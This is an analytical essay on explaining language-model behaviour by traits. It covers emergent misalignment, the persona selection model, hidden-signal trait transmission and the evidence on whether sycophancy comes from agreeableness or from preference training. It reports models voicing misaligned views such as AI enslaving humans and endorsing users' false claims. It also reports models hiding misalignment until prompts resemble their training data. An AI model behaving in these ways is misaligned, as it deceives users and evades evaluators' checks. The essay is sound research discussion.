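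This comes close to meeting the strict definition. The general rating improved on the past frequency of each failure, which mentions no trait, by far more than chance would explain. Dropping that rating lowered the 80 percent figure by only about one point in the original 12 models, but this may understate its contribution, because it correlated at .97 with the rating for the particular failure, which could supply most of the same information. The test also used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a deceptive option may not deceive anyone in conversation. And "broadly bad character" is again not the only possible explanation, since corrupting data may just weaken a model's safety training more than harmless data does.

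### Whether anyone predicted emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a broad change from narrow training came as a surprise. In February 2025 researchers reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and gives no warning. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

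In the two most relevant controls, models did not change in this way. One group was trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the change. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent mattered as well as the content of its replies.

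That conclusion is close to a trait explanation, but they drew it from the results. They write that the original finding surprised even researchers in the field. The idea that language models simulate characters dates from at least 2022, so someone could have used it to predict emergent misalignment, but the surprise suggests that few people, if any, did.

A year after the first report, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a general version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's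 code is probably malicious and would do other harmful things, whereas someone who writes the same code for a security class is just being helpful.

Marks and colleagues were explaining results they already knew, but a theory can still earn support this way. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, and the explanation supported his theory because the theory allowed no other answer. The persona selection model allows many. A person who writes insecure code without mentioning it might be a saboteur, careless, or joking. A careless Assistant should give sloppy advice about cooking, not announce plans to enslave anyone. To make a forecast with the model, someone has to choose the character before seeing the result.

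A rival explanation that doesn't involve character is that any sufficiently odd training may erode a model's safety training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88 percent of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52 percent after training on toilet-related themes. We can't simply subtract these figures from GPT-4o's 20 percent, because the models and the grading differ. Gupta and colleagues found that the misalignment rate for the same replies could range from 3.7 to 12.9 percent depending on the judge and the cutoff.

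The control in which the user asks for insecure code does not clearly rule out oddness as the explanation, because the same code is a much less surprising reply when the user has asked for it. Researchers who study inoculation prompting, which deliberately adds such requests to training data, have suggested that training changes a model less when the replies are less surprising. A better test would be to train copies of one model on replies that are equally improbable but imply different characters, such as secret sabotage and secret generosity. If only the sabotage made the model malicious, the persona account would predict a difference that oddness alone does not.

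### What the persona account has predicted since

Marks and colleagues make forecasts that could fail. For example, a developer could train a model that must keep its system prompt secret to say either that it doesn't know what the prompt contains or that it can't reveal the contents. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so under the persona account, training on it should make the model more willing to lie elsewhere. Someone forecasting only from how often the model keeps secrets would expect training on either reply to have the same effect.

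Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had some success testing a related account with measurements made before training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they propose that a default persona influences what a model does even when it plays other characters. If so, a habit should spread to other characters when the model learns it while playing something close to its default persona, but not when it learns it while playing something remote. They fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The greater the distance, the more the habit was confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of .72 in one model and .59 in another.

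Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, which brought the two sets of activations much closer. Next, they taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt. Flattery was less than 6 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, compared with 26 points in the original model. The forecast succeeded, but it may not need the word "persona", since one could predict the same results by saying that a habit spreads between prompts that put the model in similar internal states.

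Other findings are harder for the persona account to accommodate.

- In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The trained model could become misaligned too, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It is hard to say what sort of character the remaining numbers imply.
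- *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting can hide the misalignment instead of preventing it. The model behaves well on standard questions, then gives misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data. A character who was only following instructions should not do that.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviors separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. If one broad trait had risen by the same amount in each, their profiles should have been more alike.
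- When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last few layers of a model on unsafe medical advice, it could learn to give that advice with less spread to other topics than when they trained every layer. The examples implied the same character either way.

A defender of the theory could explain each of these by adding an assumption, such as that the Assistant has become a character who misbehaves only in certain settings. Such additions only protect the theory unless they come with a prediction made beforehand.

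Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from complete. In their experiments, the spillover from fine-tuning and the spillover from reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait correlated at only .42, and the model doesn't explain why the method should matter so much. Marks and colleagues themselves say they are unsure how complete the model is. The evidence so far supports the modest claim that asking what character the data implies helps people guess the direction of change better than chance.

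### Prediction without a cause

Boag accepted that traits help to predict behavior but denied that they explain it. Even if traits predicted behavior much better than simpler forecasts do, he could still be right about causes. When training for honesty lowers a model's narcissism, the training has changed both traits, perhaps through separate changes to the weights, so the change in honesty need not have caused the drop in narcissism. Hunter and colleagues also found little sign of an internal structure matching the behavioral factors. In an earlier version of their experiment, with a different Qwen model and six behavioral factors, only one factor reappeared above chance in how training shifted the activations.

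But the circularity objection is that "agreeable" only redescribes the approvals of wrong figures, which is a stronger claim than Boag needs here. A log of budget conversations supports an inference about poems only if we add the claim that models that approve wrong figures also tend to praise bad poems. That claim is part of the trait attribution, and it could have been false. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas roughly as collections of correlated tendencies and describes them as useful for predicting behavior in new situations. If the claim predicts A's response to poems better than A's arithmetic score and the average model's response do, the attribution is informative even if the trait doesn't cause the response, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm it doesn't cause.

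An engineer who wants to change A still needs to know whether the two habits have a common cause. One way to find out is to retrain a copy of A to correct wrong sums, then count how many bad poems it praises. Retraining a second copy on something unrelated would show how much of the change comes from retraining in general.

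## A full worked case of explaining sycophancy by agreeableness

People who see a model endorse a user's false statement often say it did so because it is agreeable. Few of them have retrained a copy of the model to find out what its habits have in common. Researchers have now tested most parts of the claim, though seldom on the same models.

Stated as a comparison, the claim is that agreeableness made model A, with no hidden instructions, approve 398 where model B corrected the figure.

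If "agreeable" means only that A goes along with what users assert, the test on forty false statements already supports the claim. But people who use the psychologist's word usually mean something richer and harder to defend, namely that A approves wrong figures because it is trusting, kind and accommodating.

### Checking the questionnaire items

Before looking at any data, the engineer should mark any questionnaire items that restate the behavior. The first four items below come from *The IPIP-NEO-60*, a short Big Five questionnaire by Maples, Williamson and colleagues. The fifth comes from the longer cooperation scale in the same public item pool. The last is part of the HEXACO definition of low agreeableness, as quoted in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025). HEXACO is a six-factor model that treats honesty and humility as a separate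 factor.

| Item | Does it restate approving a false statement? |
|---|---|
| Trust others | No, though it is close. A model could trust a user's honesty and still check the sum. |
| Believe that others have good intentions | No. Well-meaning people make mistakes. |
| Love to help others | No. Correcting the budget would help. |
| Take advantage of others (reverse-keyed) | No. Flattering a user for gain would lower the score. |
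| Contradict others (reverse-keyed) | Yes. |
| Stubborn in defending their point of view (reverse-keyed) | Partly. It restates giving up a correct answer under pressure. |

The claim passes this check if the engineer drops the last two items. Agreeableness is mostly about how people treat one another, and a model could be kind and forgiving while correcting every wrong figure.

The choice of items can also bias the result, even if no item restates the behavior. Straightforwardness, or frankness, is one of the six parts of agreeableness in the standard inventory, and a frank model would correct the sum. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2017) analyzed 104 items from many questionnaires and likewise found a separate part, labeled morality, alongside compassion, trust, affability and modesty. A researcher who leaves out frankness and honest dealing will measure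 a kind of agreeableness that is more likely to correlate with sycophancy.

### A study of 275 characters

The most direct study of the question so far is *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, by Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026). They used four parts of agreeableness that they considered relevant to sycophancy (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy) and left out the other two, straightforwardness and modesty.

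They wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, covering each one's background, job, personality and way of speaking. One is a private equity partner who strips failing manufacturers of their assets. Others are a therapist for victims of domestic abuse and a monk who prays all day for an end to suffering. Thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, then did two things with each character:

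1. The model rated how well each of 40 questionnaire items described the character, from 1 to 5. The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the character's agreeableness.
2. The model played the character and responded to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement, usually with a phrase such as "Don't you agree?" It had to agree, disagree, or do either partially. Agreeing scored 1, disagreeing 0, and both partial answers .5. The average was the character's sycophancy.

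The models also responded to the same messages in the role of a generic assistant. The table gives the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy across the characters, then the average sycophancy scores for the less agreeable half of the characters, the more agreeable half, and the generic assistant.

| Model | Correlation | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | No character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
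| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | .01 | .09 | .36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | .03 | .09 | .12 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | .80 | .01 | .06 | .17 |
| Phi-4 Mini | .68 | .11 | .17 | .36 |
| LFM2 2.6B | .64 | .14 | .21 | .32 |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | .25 | .33 | .46 |
| SmolLM3 3B | .42 | .15 | .20 | .41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .40 | .30 | .34 | .40 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | .22 | .39 | .42 | .48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | .01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
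| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | .62 | .57 | .37 |
| Yi 6B | −.29 | .54 | .54 | .51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | .41 | .40 | .39 |

Nine of the thirteen models showed a significant positive correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy, ranging from .22 to .868 (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-OSS 20B had the strongest negative correlation, at −.475. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, so its sycophancy could not vary with any trait.

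The differences in sycophancy are less impressive than the correlations suggest. Llama's more agreeable characters scored only 8 points higher than its less agreeable ones. Llama's rank correlation was only .58, so its .87 correlation depends a good deal on how far apart some characters were. GPT-OSS's two halves differed by only 1.5 points, so its negative correlation reflects a consistent but tiny effect. The abstract gives 2.33 as the largest standardized difference between the two halves, but the largest in the paper's results is 1.28.

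A more serious problem for anyone interested in false statements is that Shah and colleagues designed the test's opinions to be debatable, so a character who agrees may not be making a mistake. The character might also agree sincerely. A gentle therapist could well share the user's view, in one message, that schools should abolish grades because they cause stress. The same therapist ought to object when the user suggests, in another, that people who discuss their mental health at work just want attention. A character who also agreed with the opposite opinion in a separate conversation would more clearly be deferring to the user.

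### What a correlation across characters supports

Both scores come from the same description. The model reads about the therapist, rates her as sympathetic, and then plays someone sympathetic. A sentence about a character avoiding arguments can raise both the agreeableness rating and the agreement score without either affecting the other. An engineer could check how much this matters by deleting everything about personality and manner from the descriptions, leaving only jobs and backgrounds.

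The correlation is still useful to someone who writes characters for a role-playing app. In nine of these models, a description that makes a character seem kinder also tends to make it agree a little more. "The therapist agreed because she is agreeable" is a fair summary, as long as everyone understands it as a claim about the description's effect.

Nothing follows about a model with no character to play, and the last column of the table suggests that something else is at work there. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters scored lower than the generic assistant. For Llama, the line that best fits the characters' scores is

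*S* = −.11 + .35*A*

where *S* is sycophancy and *A* is agreeableness. A character with the highest possible agreeableness, 1, would score .24 on this line, but Llama scored .36 with no character. So even if the generic assistant were as agreeable as the scale allows, the pattern among the characters wouldn't account for how often it agreed.

The engineer's claim about A compares two models without characters. The eleven models that Kocielnik and colleagues compared are closer to that case, and among them the link between agreeableness and deferring was slightly negative and very uncertain. The persona study is therefore almost no evidence either way about A.

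### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, came closer to testing the claim itself, because they changed the models' weights and then gave the models false statements. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite each one to sound warmer while keeping its content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some versions of the questions, the user also stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

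When users stated false beliefs, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Their error rate was also about 7 points higher on questions where users stated no false belief. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore reflect a greater readiness to agree with the user, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy.

Several checks support warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, apart from one model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the result. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had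 a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

None of the training examples needed to contain the behavior that the researchers later measured, so the explanation "this copy endorsed more false statements because of its training in warmth" isn't circular. But the training could still have partly taught agreement directly, if the warmer rewrites also approved of more of what users had said. Warmth is also only part of agreeableness. The cold replies were direct as well as unemotional, so the comparison between warm and cold may also reflect a difference in frankness.

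These results make it plausible that warmth contributes to A's sycophancy. The engineer would still have to show that A is warmer than B, which nobody has yet measured. Even if it is, the gap between them, 31 versus 4 false statements out of 40, is far larger than the effect of warmth in this study.

### Where sycophancy falls among other traits

Hunter and colleagues found three factors in the models' behavior in their spillover experiments. Sycophancy and agreeableness loaded on different factors, where a loading is the correlation between a trait and a factor.

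| Trait | Factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 1 | .86 |
| Power-seeking | 1 | .81 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | .73 |
| Agreeableness | 2 | .88 |
| Caring about the user | 2 | .83 |
| Honesty and humility | 3 | .92 |

We can't conclude from this analysis that the two traits are unrelated. Factor analysis leaves open how to orient the factors, and the researchers used varimax, a rotation that requires the factors to be uncorrelated and makes each loading as close as possible to either large or zero. The traits may still correlate, since each can load on several factors.

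With uncorrelated factors, the correlation that the factors imply between two traits is the sum of the products of their loadings:

*r* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + *s*₃*a*₃

Here *s* is sycophancy's loadings and *a* is agreeableness's. We know that *s*₁ is .73 and *a*₂ is .88. If all the other loadings were zero, the correlation would be zero. But if sycophancy also loaded .40 on the second factor, the correlation would be .40 × .88, or about .35, and the table above would look the same. The researchers' table also gives only each trait's largest loading, so anyone using this result should check the smaller ones, which they plot separately.

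There are two other reasons for caution. When Hunter and colleagues removed test questions that measured several traits at once, they may also have removed some of the overlap between agreeableness and sycophancy. And because several attempts to make models more agreeable failed, the data contain fewer examples of strongly agreeable models than of strongly narcissistic ones.

Still, grouping sycophancy with narcissism has a parallel in people. In the HEXACO model, people who flatter others to get what they want score low on honesty-humility, while agreeableness covers patience, forgiveness and willingness to compromise. In the summary of human research that Hunter and colleagues gave Claude for its forecasts, sycophancy was expected to arise both when people flatter for advantage and when they give in because they dislike conflict. A test that counts both as sycophancy may link it to either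 trait, depending on which kind the questions bring out.

Evidence from inside models doesn't favor agreeableness either. Jain and colleagues computed directions for sycophancy and the six HEXACO traits in four small models. The sycophancy direction was closest to the one for extraversion. It was also somewhat similar to the one for honesty-humility, which is odd because flattery is supposed to indicate a lack of that trait. These results are preliminary, the study didn't test steering, and the sycophancy and extraversion directions may both reflect enthusiastic writing. No one has shown that the agreeableness feature Zhang and colleagues steered affects whether a model accepts a wrong sum.

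GPT-OSS's characters and, less certainly, the factor table suggest that a model can have more agreeableness and less sycophancy, or the reverse. That would be impossible if the two words named the same trait. This protects the richer claim about A from the charge of circularity, but it also means that the claim may be false, since A could flatter people while having little patience or kindness.

### Explaining the approval by training

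The main rival explanation is that A approves wrong figures because people rewarded agreement when they rated its replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed test of this explanation. The five assistants it studied had all learned from human feedback, and all tended to praise work that the user liked and to give up correct answers when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions.

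Sharma and colleagues then analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a human preference dataset. GPT-4 labeled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. When they used a model of human preferences to select replies or to train a language model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

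Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found an even weaker preference once they separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They examined three datasets, including a larger sample from the source that Sharma and colleagues had used. Raters in that source preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims, where agreeing is the right answer. For false moral and interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the international raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

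A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simplified case, all approving replies to a prompt earn one reward and all correcting replies another. If *p* is the chance that the model approves before training and *p*′ the chance afterward, then

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*P*/(1 − *P*))^*β*

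where *P* is the share of raters who prefer the approving reply and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose that a model approves 398 in 20 percent of replies, and that 60 percent of raters prefer approval. With *β* at 1, the rate rises to 27 percent. With *β* at 5, it rises to about 66 percent. If only 40 percent of raters preferred approval, the same strong training would reduce the rate to about 3 percent. A model that almost never approved the figure to begin with would hardly change.

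Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each of many factual questions, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Correction scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for 30 to 40 percent of them.

They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the one they kept agreed more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This result was partly guaranteed, because picking the highest-scoring reply favors whatever scores well. It was not entirely guaranteed, because the researchers had identified the two groups of prompts using replies from a different model.

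The training explanation is plausible for A but unconfirmed. A's developer could test it by comparing copies of A saved before and after the training stage that used ratings.

### Whether training and the trait compete

A man may keep quiet at dinner because he is shy, and be shy because of how his parents treated him. Similarly, A may have approved 398 because it tends to accept what users assert, and have that tendency because raters rewarded agreement. The trait word was empty because it didn't explain why A has the tendency, which the training explanation does.

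Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how fairly sensible ratings could produce such a tendency. If most users in the data are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn to agree with users in general.

Their second experiment, on one small model, shows how training could produce a little sycophancy by rewarding something like agreeableness. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge in place of human raters. Some versions of the judge's instructions emphasized a value such as empathy or supportiveness, and others played the same value down. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing them down. The researchers chose these 20 values because they expected this effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

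Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer without using any ratings, and the models became more sycophantic. Training on human approval and training in warmth can therefore each produce sycophancy.

The two explanations do compete if A learned something narrower than agreeableness. In that case, A should approve mistakes mainly on the kinds of prompt where raters rewarded approval, and should be no kinder or more patient than B in conversations where there is nothing to approve. If A is agreeable in the psychologist's sense, it should be kinder than B in those conversations too. An engineer could test this by comparing A and B with users who are rude, upset or slow to understand but say nothing false.

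A third possibility, which involves neither, is that a chatbot's memory feature added a profile of the user to A's prompt and not to B's. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing such a profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This could account for part of the difference between A and B.

### The claim rewritten

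Part of the original claim still holds. The engineer's earlier tests show that A can multiply, and they are evidence of a tendency that covers facts as well as sums. Studies of other models suggest that training is a likely source of that tendency, though A's developer hasn't tested this.

"Agreeable" has to go, at least in the psychologist's sense. Nobody has measured whether A is kinder, more trusting or more patient than B, and the research on other models shows only a modest effect of warmth and no reliable link with agreeableness as a whole. If A turned out to be warmer than B, and a copy trained to be colder approved fewer mistakes, the engineer could add warmth as a partial cause. For now, the strongest version that the evidence allows is this:

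Neither prompt contained hidden instructions or a user profile. Model A approved 398, while model B corrected it, because A is more inclined to accept what users state as fact. Training that rewarded agreement or warmth may have made A more inclined to do this.
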